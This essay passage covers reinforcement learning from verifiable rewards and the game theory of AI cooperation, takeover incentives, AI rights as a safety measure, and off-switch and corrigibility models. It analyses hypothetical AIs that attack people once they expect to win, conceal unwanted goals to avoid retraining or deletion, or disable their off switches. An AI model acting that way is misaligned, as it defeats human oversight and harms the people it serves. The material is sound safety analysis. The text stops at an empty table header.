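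Practising single steps works much better, because 94% of groups will contain both right and wrong attempts. If practice raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the chance of solving the whole five-step problem rises from about 1 in 400 to 0.7^5, or about 1 in 6, even though the model has not practised any five-step problems.

Wang and colleagues tested this with four artificial systems of algebra, chosen so that models could not have memorised the answers. In one, based on a cipher machine with three rotors, each element is three letters. Combining two elements means adding the letters' positions, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. For example, ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 single operations, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

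Before training, the models failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, and averaged about 60% success on that 22.6%. This is good evidence that rewarding models on short tasks can enable them to solve much longer ones.

Whether the ability is new depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. A model with a 0.24% chance of success will fail 128 times in a row 73% of the time, but it would probably succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Wang and colleagues define a capability by whether a model can succeed within a reasonable number of attempts, which is sensible for people who want to use the model. Someone who asks only whether the base model could already reach the solution would conclude from the same result that it could.

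Some of the early failures may also have been due to how the model presented its answers. The marking program accepted only an exact answer in a box, and the average reward was close to zero when training began. Lyu's results show how much such a rule can understate what an untrained model knows.

The problems also told the model which operations to perform and in what order. In research, people often know how to do each step but not which steps to take. Better arithmetic won't supply a new idea, although it does make it practical to follow up an idea that takes many steps once somebody has it. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well.

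### A little help from a teacher

When a model failed every attempt at some problems, Cai and colleagues showed it how to solve a few of them. They first gave it 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones it could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. A teacher model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these for the model to imitate. Finally, the model practised on problems of suitable difficulty, with rewards for correct answers. The researchers repeated this process three times with each of five models.

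On average, the new training raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts (counting a problem once for each model that failed it). After the new training, the models solved 226 of these. Total failures fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed 38 problems that the base models had solved.

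If the gain is real, a model can get past a limit it reaches under ordinary RLVR. No model needed more than 103 worked solutions in total. But learning from those solutions is imitation, so the result does not show that outcome rewards alone can expand a model's abilities. The experiment also did not test the careful choice of practice problems without the teacher's solutions, so it can't separate their effects.

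Some of the scores are also odd. One of the five models was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, yet before the experiment it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems when given one attempt at each. A limit on answer length might explain this. Ordinary RLVR also beat the new method on two of the three benchmarks for Qwen3-8B. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have only 30 problems each, so a single problem changes either score by more than three points.

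Cai and colleagues also cite research in which longer and more carefully controlled training extended what models could solve, even without this method. So the pattern Yue and colleagues found is common but not inevitable.

### What pass@k can and cannot show

A model that fails 256 times in a row may still be able to solve the problem. If its attempts are independent, a success rate of up to about 1.2% is consistent with that result at the usual 95% confidence level. A language model also gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so strictly speaking no solution is absent from it. Pass@k can therefore show that solutions have become more or less common, but not that a model had no chance of finding them.

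With many attempts, a model is also more likely to reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Models don't guess evenly across that range, but a model that gives more varied answers has more chances to be lucky. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model. Some of the base models' recovery at high k may therefore come from bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number. Checking the reasoning in the successful attempts would show how much of the recovery is due to luck.

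Success on this measure also has little practical use unless a person or program can recognise the correct attempt. When a computer program has good tests, 256 attempts that include a correct one may be almost as useful as a single correct answer. But a person who receives 256 conflicting answers to a medical question is hardly better off. Making a rare success reliable is valuable in such cases, even if it creates no new ability in Yue and colleagues' sense.

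If a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved, it can't have copied the whole proof from its training text and is very unlikely to have guessed it. The proof would therefore be strong evidence that the system as a whole can go beyond what people have written, but it would not show which part of the training was responsible. The developers might have used human-written proofs, scores for individual steps, or thousands of attempts followed by automatic checking, and AI companies often keep these details private. Researchers could credit the outcome rewards only if the base model failed on the same problem with the same tools and number of attempts.

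### What pre-training contributes

AlphaZero could begin with random moves because a random player still wins some games against another random player. A language model can't learn maths that way. If an untrained network picks each token at random from 100,000 possibilities, the chance that it writes one particular five-token answer is 1 in 10^25, so it would almost certainly never earn a reward. R1-Zero began with a model that already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems, so some of its answers could earn rewards from the start.

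Pretraining also gives the model the language it reasons in, the mathematical facts it uses and some habits that later look like discoveries. The 4B base model of Zhang and colleagues already wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per answer, and outcome training raised this to 5.7. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese because its base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, had been pretrained mainly on those languages.

The same rewards can have very different effects on different starting models. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, ordinary RLVR raised the average pass@256 of Qwen3-8B by 14 points and lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 15. The contrast between Qwen and Llama also appeared with self-play in SPIRAL and with random rewards. Reporting only the reward and the final score therefore leaves out much of the explanation.

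R1-Zero is therefore good evidence for a limited version of the practical claim. Rewards for correct answers, with no worked examples in that stage, can turn a model that occasionally solves hard problems into one that usually does. They can probably also teach a model to do tasks it couldn't do before, if it can practise the parts of those tasks. But only the last stage of R1-Zero's training used outcomes alone, and the model began that stage with knowledge that people had worked out and written down over centuries.

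Researchers could measure this contribution by pretraining several models on the same amount of text, but including little or no mathematics for some of them, and then giving them all the same rewarded practice. If the models trained on little or no mathematics caught up with the others, the rewards would account for more of R1-Zero's success. If they never began to improve, that success would depend heavily on what people had already written.

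## Would capable agents respect constraints because cooperation pays?

An agent that is very good at getting results might still respect limits if it would lose more than it gained by breaking them. Some researchers hope this will keep powerful AI systems peaceful even if nobody manages to give them good goals. Game theory supports this hope when the players expect to keep dealing with each other, can notice and punish a breach, and cannot expect to win outright by breaking the rules. The last condition is the most doubtful for AI, because a system that keeps getting more capable may eventually expect to win.

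### How patient must a player be?

In the quota game, a fishing fleet gets T = 5 (the temptation) if it breaks the quota while the other fleet keeps it, R = 3 (the reward for cooperating) if both keep it, and P = 1 (the punishment) if both break it. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff next season counts compared with the same payoff now. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next season is worth 9 now. Players may discount the future because they are impatient or because the game might end.

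Suppose each fleet keeps the quota until the other breaks it, then breaks it for ever. A fleet that always keeps the quota earns

$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}$$

A fleet that breaks it gets T once and P in every later season, which is worth

$$T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}$$

Keeping the quota is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

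$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With these payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. This matches the 50% threshold in the language models' prisoner's dilemma tournaments.

An AI system's discount factor, δ, may depend on how soon its developers will replace it. If there is a 60% chance that they replace it after each round, and the system cares only about what it achieves itself, its δ is at most 0.4. The threat of retaliation would then not be enough to stop it from cheating.

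The calculation also holds only if the other fleet notices every breach. If that fleet notices a breach with probability d each season, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + d). This is 0.8 if the fleet notices one breach in four and about 0.91 if it notices one in ten.

Cooperation also fails if both fleets know in advance which season will be the last. Neither would have any reason to keep the quota in the last season, because no retaliation could follow. Both would therefore expect a breach in that season whatever they did in the one before, so they would have no reason to keep the quota in the second-to-last season either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier season, back to the first.

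Finally, retaliation has to hurt the fleet it targets, and the other fleet has to be willing to carry it out. Permanent retaliation also lowers the retaliating fleet's own payoff by 2 a season, so both fleets might prefer to forgive and start cooperating again. But a fleet that expects forgiveness has less reason to cooperate in the first place.

### Stable arrangements can be bad ones

By the folk theorem, a more general result, if players are patient enough and can see what the others do, almost any average payoffs that the game allows can come from an equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it could guarantee for itself. Games with more than two players need a further technical condition. In the quota game, a fleet can guarantee itself 1 a season by always breaking the quota.

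Both fleets keeping the quota is therefore only one of many possibilities. Suppose fleet A breaks the quota every other season while B always keeps it, and if either departs from this pattern, both break the quota forever. A averages 4 a season and B averages 1.5. B would prefer a fair deal, but 1.5 is still better than the 1 it would get if both always broke the quota. The arrangement is stable if δ is at least about 0.85. Both fleets breaking the quota every season is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

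Repetition can also support cooperation against outsiders. The two fleets might agree to hold back fish so the town has to pay more. Similarly, AI systems that learned to cooperate with one another could do so in ways that harm people.

The minimum payoff a player can guarantee itself matters most when the players are unequal. If a powerful player can limit a weak one's payoff to almost nothing, the folk theorem allows equilibria in which the weak player gets hardly more than that.

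### When breaking the rules might win the game

So far, the worst that can happen after a breach is a long dispute. Suppose instead that a fleet that breaks the quota has a chance q of driving its rival out of the bay and earning 5 a season forever. If it fails, it gets 1 a season as before. Its expected payoff in each later season is 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Replacing P with this gives a threshold of 2/(4 − 4q).

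| Chance of permanent dominance | Expected payoff per season afterwards | Discount factor needed for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 3 | None below 1 is enough |

When q is 0.5, the fleet expects to earn 3 a season after cheating, the same as if it had kept the quota. It also has the extra 2 from the season in which it cheated, so cheating is the better choice however patient the fleet is.

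An agent's record of cooperation may therefore show only that cheating has not yet been worthwhile. At δ = 0.8, keeping the quota is worthwhile as long as q is no more than 0.375. A fleet that is slowly getting stronger might keep the quota for twenty years and then break it once q passes 0.375, even though its goals have not changed.

Making cooperation worth more makes it more robust. If R were 4 instead of 3, cheating would become the better choice for every δ only when q reached 0.75.

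### Contracts and property for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose raising the value of peace by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. The proposal concerns AIs that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are powerful enough to have some chance, but no certainty, of escaping human control.

In their model, people and AIs can either attack or ignore each other. An attack by people could mean shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking complete control of them. An attack by AIs means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are the fishing fleets' multiplied by a thousand:

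| | AIs attack | AIs ignore people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People ignore AIs** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Unlike a season of overfishing, an attack is meant to be final, so there are no later rounds for retaliation. Both sides therefore attack, just as both would overfish in a single round of the quota game, and each ends up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions about the payoffs would give a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

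They argue that present law makes matters worse. A company owns its AI system and may delete it at will. The company gains from replacing a system that doesn't do quite what the company wants, while everyone else shares the risk that the system will fight back. Legal penalties do little more to deter an AI that already expects the company to delete it.

Salib and Goldstein find that a right not to be deleted would be a fragile remedy. In one version of their model, people exploit the AIs but treat them well enough that the AIs get 1,500 from obeying, more than the 1,000 they would get from a war, while people get 3,500. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to share, because the AIs would need at least 1,000 to obey and people would need at least 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. Even when the arrangement works, people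 could not safely stop exploiting the AIs, because the AIs would then do better by attacking.

Contracts work differently because they can leave both sides better off. An AI might design a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers. Without a contract, whichever side delivered first would risk getting nothing back, but a court can enforce a deal that small. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on a long series of small deals. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack.

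They also point to evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for a long time have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but the people on both sides needed food, sleep and time to raise children, and could not make a million copies of themselves.

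### How much does peace have to be worth?

The figure of 1,667 deals ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed, but sometimes no number of deals is enough. An endless series of payoffs of 3 is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, and this exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999, the whole series is worth 3,000.

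How patient an agent must be depends on how often the two sides trade. With one deal a year, an agent that discounted the future by 1% a year would attack. With one deal a day, a daily δ of 0.9994 equals about 0.80 over a year, so an agent could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer to trade. Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of agreements, which would help their case further. Their numbers are only illustrations, and applying the argument would require estimating how quickly the gains from trade arrive compared with the size of the prize for winning.

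Trade also doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. If one side is going to attack, the other still does better by attacking (1,000) than by offering to trade (0). The contracts turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best only for a player who is confident enough that the other will cooperate too. Suppose peaceful trade is worth V in total and a player believes that the other side will stay peaceful with probability c. Trading is then better when

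$$cV > 5000c + 1000(1-c), \quad\text{or}\quad c > \frac{1000}{V-4000}$$

| Total value of peaceful trade | Confidence needed in the other side |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

Peace that is only just more profitable than war would therefore break down at the slightest suspicion. It has to be much more profitable.

Mutual dependence can help by making an attack less rewarding. Suppose people and AIs rely on each other so heavily that a successful attack is worth only 2,500, because it destroys labour and equipment the attacker needs. Peace, which is worth 3,000, is then an equilibrium even if the two sides choose only once. But the dependence must be mutual. If an attack is still worth 4,000 to the AIs, they do better by attacking, whether or not people attack. People can work this out, so both sides attack, even though people had come to rely on the AIs.

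A more basic problem is that in Salib and Goldstein's model, the gains from trade keep adding up while the value of an attack stays at 5,000. An AI that had captured the world's power stations and factories could go on using them. Suppose trade with people brings an AI 10 a year, while seizing everything they own would bring it 70 a year after a war that loses it 200. The AI gains more from war if 60/(1 − δ) is greater than 200, which is true whenever the discount factor δ is above 0.7. Patience helps keep the peace between fishing fleets, but here it makes war more attractive, because the loss happens once and the gains continue.

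### Would people still have anything to sell?

AIs could buy resources from people at first, but once people had sold those, trade would continue only if human work was still useful. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage might keep it useful even if AIs became better than people at everything. They describe a lawyer who can earn $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires the accountant.

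An AI's equivalent of the lawyer's time might be computer chips. People do not need advanced chips to live, so an AI that was short of them could pay people to maintain its machines and save the chips for whatever it valued most. But if it was short of energy, employing people would use up energy it needed. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve.

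Comparative advantage explains why trading with people can be better than ignoring them, but not why it would be better than robbing them. The lawyer saves $200 by hiring the accountant, but that saving would give her little reason not to take the accountant's house if she could do so without consequences.

Salib and Goldstein mention one drastic way to make robbery less attractive, a system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs if they took over. This would reduce what AIs could gain from a takeover, but people would have to live with the risk of the system going off by accident.

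A side that is stronger now but expects to be weaker later also has a reason to attack before the balance shifts. This is sometimes called the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who said that fear of Athens' growing power led Sparta into war. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to overcome this problem, and large gains would help. But the same contracts would let AIs build up wealth and computing power, which could increase q. People's reason to keep the peace depends on what they expect to get from it later, so a growing q could undermine peace long before any AI was strong enough to win.

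### Would powerful AIs need the law themselves?

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that people should worry less about whether future machines share human values and more about whether machines and people live under the same laws. In his view, if there are many AIs, they will need some way to keep the peace among themselves. An AI that robbed people would then alarm other AIs, because they might be robbed next. Even weak people could keep their property, much as retired people do today, because taking it would damage a system that the strong also rely on.

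Salib and Goldstein cite a historical case that partly fits this idea. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants who had lent them money could not get it back and became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. Robbing one group frightened others away, as Hanson's argument implies it would. But the Inquisition kept going because the people who bore the cost could not stop it.

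Powerful agents can also limit whom the law protects. Slave-owning societies had elaborate laws of property and contract, and free citizens did not usually conclude from the treatment of slaves that they would be next. AIs might likewise deny people the law's protection if the difference between an AI and a person was clear enough.

People would probably be safer in a world with AIs at many levels of ability than in one with a few equally powerful ones. The weaker AIs would have their own reasons to oppose a rule that let the strong rob the weak. Even the strongest AI might be weaker than all the others combined, so a coalition could still restrain it. This protection would fail if one AI could defeat everyone else, or if the AIs could easily make deals that left people out.

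Law may also help in the stag hunt, where each side needs a reason to expect the other to be peaceful. Salib and Goldstein describe law as a Schelling point, a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. This would make peace easier to choose when it is already the most profitable outcome, but it would not make peace more profitable.

### Can an agent make itself trustworthy?

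All these arguments concern incentive constraints, which last only as long as the incentive. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that self-interest can give an agent reason to accept more lasting constraints. He contrasted a straightforward maximiser, which does whatever benefits it most each time, with a constrained maximiser, which keeps agreements with those it expects to do the same, even when it could gain by cheating. If others can tell the two apart, they will offer the constrained maximiser agreements that they would not offer the straightforward one.

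Whether an agent does better by being trustworthy depends on how accurately others can judge its character. Suppose an agent plays a single round of the quota game with a partner that is a constrained maximiser and judges the agent's character correctly with probability a. The partner keeps the quota only if it trusts the agent, and the agent can see whether it is trusted. A trustworthy agent then gets 3 if the partner judges correctly and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2a. An untrustworthy agent gets 1 if the partner judges correctly and 5 otherwise, for an average of 5 − 4a. Being trustworthy is better on average when a is above 2/3. At 90% accuracy, the trustworthy agent averages 2.8 and the untrustworthy one 1.4, but if the partner is only guessing, they average 2 and 3.

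Training on outcomes could produce an internalised constraint if an agent's partners could read its dispositions well enough, because agents that were really disposed to keep agreements would then earn more reward. But if the partners judged only by behaviour they could see, training would favour agents that behaved well when watched. People can inspect a neural network's weights in a way that they can't inspect a human mind, but working out an agent's intentions from those billions of numbers is harder.

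An agent that could edit its own goals might make itself trustworthy. Suppose an AI promises to share its discoveries if a laboratory gives it more computers. The laboratory refuses because the AI would gain nothing by sharing once it had the computers. If the AI could make keeping the promise one of its goals, and prove that it had done so, both sides would gain. Like the paperclip-making AI that Häggström describes, this one would change its goals only because others' response would serve its original ones.

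Three difficulties limit this idea:

- Pretending to change would be even better for the AI than changing. It might also hide a mechanism that restored its old goals later, so other agents would need very good evidence.
- The same ability makes threats more believable. In a negotiation over $100, an AI could change itself so that it would rather have nothing than accept less than $80. The other side might give in, but two AIs that both did this would get nothing.
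- An AI that no other agent could harm would have no reason to make the change.

Gauthier's argument has a similar limit. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with those it wants to cooperate with, but it owes nothing to those who can't offer it anything. If people became useless to AIs, an AI could be trustworthy towards its partners and still ignore people.

In *On Bilateral Contractualism as a Condition for Alignment*, Cano applies the idea of mutual advantage to training. Suppose a system has learned a goal that its developers do not want. If admitting this leads to retraining or deletion, the system has a reason to hide the goal and behave well until the developers can no longer stop it. Cano therefore proposes that the system should do at least as well by being honest as by deceiving them. For example, developers might respond to an admission with temporary restrictions and more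 tests instead of immediate deletion.

This would reduce the incentive to hide, but developers would have to let the system keep some of what it wants. If a system thinks hiding has a 10% chance of letting it achieve everything it wants, honesty has to leave it with at least a tenth of that. Developers may be willing to accept this when the unwanted goal is harmless, but not when it is dangerous. They would also have to concede more as the system gets better at hiding. Cano's remedy is therefore most practical for weak systems with mild faults, which are also the easiest to control by other means.

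### Does competition favour agents that keep to limits?

If many AIs compete over a long period, which kinds survive and spread matters more than what any one of them chooses. Human history gives some reason for optimism. People compete, yet they value fairness, loyalty and keeping promises, plausibly because groups whose members cooperated did better than other groups, and anger at cheats helped to sustain the cooperation. Competition among AIs might produce similar values for similar reasons.

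The conditions would also have to be similar. The agents would need to be roughly equal in power, have something to gain from one another, remember who had cheated, and be able to communicate. They would also need to find it hard to calculate every consequence of their actions. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because it is difficult to work out when theft would benefit them, and mistakes can do them serious harm. An agent that could make the calculation reliably would have less use for the rule. Greater intelligence could therefore weaken internalised constraints, even if the agent still behaved well almost all the time because doing so usually benefited it.

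Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection will work against people. He expects companies and armed forces to copy the AIs that serve them best in competition, including AIs that deceive others and seek power. He adds that species that are selfish towards other species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones. Human cooperation is weak evidence against this, because it evolved mainly among humans, and people who kept their promises to each other still hunted other animals to extinction.

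A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, makes the simpler argument that an AI with moral limits will lose to one without them because it has fewer options and takes longer to decide. On this argument, developers who expect this will weaken the limits, and if even one developer builds an unrestrained AI that can improve itself, that AI will overtake the rest.

For an agent acting alone, more options never make the best one worse. But in a game, having fewer options can be an advantage, because it changes what other players do. A fleet whose boats are too small to overfish is a safer partner than one that only promises not to, so others may offer it better terms. Fewer options are a handicap when others can't see the agent's limits or don't need its cooperation. There is no room for partners in the contest A. Nobody assumes, which one AI wins completely.

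A. Nobody also argues that humans evolved morality because they needed to cooperate, and that AIs will face no such pressure. Yet he expects fierce competition to shape AIs. If those AIs needed one another as partners, they would face much the same pressure that he thinks made humans moral. His conclusion therefore assumes that they won't need partners, which is a claim about how power and ability will be distributed, not about competition itself.

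His argument does hold for agents that always cooperate, however others behave. Suppose nine in ten agents always keep the quota and the rest always break it, and they meet at random for a single round. The quota-keepers average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The quota-breakers average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, so they will spread if agents with higher payoffs are copied more. To survive this kind of selection, cooperative agents have to recognise cheats and refuse to deal with them, or someone else has to punish the cheats.

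Selection also depends on rules that people can change while they still have the power. If a company had to pay for all the damage its AI caused, an AI that cheated customers would no longer be the most profitable one to copy. Salib and Goldstein argue that property rights would let courts penalise AIs directly, since an AI with savings has something to lose. Such rules would favour AIs that avoided getting caught, so the effect on behaviour would depend on how many breaches were detected, as the threshold of 1/(1 + d) does.

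## Can the game be designed so that deferring to people is the best move?

The threat of punishment may not restrain an AI that becomes too strong to punish. Some researchers have therefore looked for games in which an AI lets people overrule it because doing so serves its own goal. The best-known example works if the AI wants what is best for the person and is unsure what that is. A more recent approach gives each AI a different goal and relies on competition to make their advice useful.

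### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action on a person's behalf. It can bypass its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose a household robot can throw out a box of old papers, switch itself off, or wait for its owner to decide. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the papers being junk, in which case throwing them out is worth +10 to her, and 0.4 to her needing them, in which case it is worth −10. Throwing them out at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the owner always knows which papers she needs, she will allow the action when it helps and stop it when it doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

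The robot therefore does better by waiting, even though it thinks the action is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with the same payoff as a person never loses by waiting for her decision, provided she always decides correctly. It gains if it thinks the action could turn out either well or badly, because it learns which from her decision.

Real owners make mistakes. If this one chooses wrongly with probability ε, whether or not the papers are junk, waiting is worth

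$$0.6 \times 10(1-\varepsilon) - 0.4 \times 10\varepsilon = 6 - 10\varepsilon$$

Waiting is better than acting at once only if ε is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least a half, waiting is better when the owner's error rate, ε, is less than 1 − p, the robot's estimate of the chance that acting would be a mistake.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a faultless owner | Wait for an owner who is wrong 5% of the time |
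|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

A robot that is certain what its owner wants gains nothing by waiting for the owner's decision, and it prefers to act if the owner ever makes mistakes. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

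They also consider a person who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from waiting over its next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure of U and the person's decision depends strongly on U. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

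Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot extremely unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence justifies makes the robot more likely to wait but less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then uncertainty may not be enough.

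### A robot that only wants to win

All of this depends on the robot having the same payoff as the person, which a win-or-lose reward does not provide. Suppose a trading program gets 1 if it beats the market this year and 0 otherwise, and it has a 70% chance of doing so if left running. If its owner switches it off, it gets 0. Suppose also that the owner will switch it off with probability s, for reasons unrelated to its chances. The program's expected reward is 0.7 if it disables the switch, but only 0.7(1 − s) if it leaves the switch alone.

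The owner might have a good reason to stop the program, for example because it is breaking the law. But the law does not affect the program's reward, so her decision gives it no reason to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such an interruption to a lightning strike. When being switched off is unrelated to the value of the action, waiting never beats the better of the other two options.

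Designers might reward a program for benefiting its owner by having her rate its work. If the program knows that the rating is its reward, it is no longer uncertain about its goal, and it gains by raising the rating in any way it can. Optimising for outcomes alone therefore doesn't by itself create the incentive to defer found in the off-switch game. Designers would have to build an agent that treats the rating as evidence of what the owner wants rather than as its goal.

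### A mistake the robot cannot notice

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when designers make a mistake in building such an agent. In its example, a safe option is worth 1 to the person and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The robot knows the formula, but only the person knows θ.

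In a tenth of cases, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus. The faulty robot calculates that the risky option is worth 2 or 54, so it chooses that option whatever the person says. In half of these cases θ is 1 and the person loses 50, which reduces her average payoff by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, her average payoff is negative whatever orders she gives.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot assigns a value of at least 2 to continuing and 0 to shutting down. It is uncertain about θ, but learning more about θ won't reveal that the sign is wrong.

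Carey then considers a robot whose programming forces it to shut down when ordered. The person can tell it to take the safe option and switch it off if it disobeys, which gives her an average payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This imposed constraint works as long as the robot can't avoid the situations in which the switch is effective. The faulty robot will avoid them if it can.

Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown causes other problems. If the reward is large, even a correctly programmed robot shuts itself down to collect it. If the reward exactly matches what the robot expects to lose, the robot will accept shutdown when avoiding the switch would leave it slightly worse off, but not when it can gain slightly by, for instance, using the switch's parts for something else. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module whose code people can check thoroughly, and a slight incentive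 for the robot to keep it.

### Would a robot that has learned enough still defer?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised another objection, which *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains for general readers. According to the forum entry *updated deference*, an AI that is unsure of its goal may do best to learn it by observing people, but once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer to them.

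The household robot example shows how this could happen. Suppose a year of watching its owner raises the robot's confidence from 60% to 99%, and she is wrong 5% of the time. Acting is then worth 9.8 and waiting for her decision is worth 9.4. The robot might even stop deferring before the year is over. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn only from the person's decision. If the household robot is still 60% confident and its owner is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5, but it could get 6 by disabling the switch, reading the papers to find out for certain whether she needs them, and then deciding.

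If the robot really is right 99% of the time, its owner benefits when it stops asking. The danger is a robot that is confident but wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so it could learn everything about people's taste in colours without questioning whether to make paperclips.

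Carey's objection and this one are therefore more serious together. The robot has to be uncertain about whatever its designers got wrong, and stay uncertain until it has corrected the mistake. Carey argues that reasoning about every possible set of human values would take far too much computation, so designers would have to rely on shortcuts, which could introduce their own mistakes.

### When the AI knows something the person doesn't

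In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. She knows which version of an operating system she has, and the AI knows whether its code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0 to both.

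| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, a person with version 1.0 expects an average of −1 and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 expects 2 and agrees, so the overall average is 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The best plan therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and the AI wants exactly what she wants.

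Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. They also show that giving the person more information can make the AI defer less.

The file example shows why. Suppose the person doesn't know her version either. The best average the pair can get is 0.5, which they reach if the AI always asks and she always agrees. If she then learns her version, she will start refusing when it is 1.0, which blocks legacy code that would have worked. The AI now does better by not asking about legacy code. It deferred more when she knew less, but her approval was automatic, so it was useless as a check.

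If the AI could tell her which kind of code it had, she could make every decision herself and average 2. But a very capable AI might know far more than it could explain, and Garber and colleagues found that allowing limited communication can also make an AI defer less.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) specifies a small set of rewards and says they guarantee that an AI accepts correction in a version of this game. It counts the switch as working only if an order to stop would turn the AI off. Designers would still have to program these rewards without mistakes like the one in Carey's example.

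### Advisers with different goals

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that, under certain conditions, a user who consults several AI advisers, each with its own goal, can do about as well as a user with one perfectly aligned adviser. They don't assume that any of these several advisers shares the user's goal.

In the paper's main example, a doctor consults AI models sponsored by rival drug companies. Each model's objective includes both patients' welfare and sales of its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient, and only the models can tell them apart.

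| Patient and drug | Benefit to patient | Payoff to adviser A | Payoff to adviser B |
|---|---|---|---|
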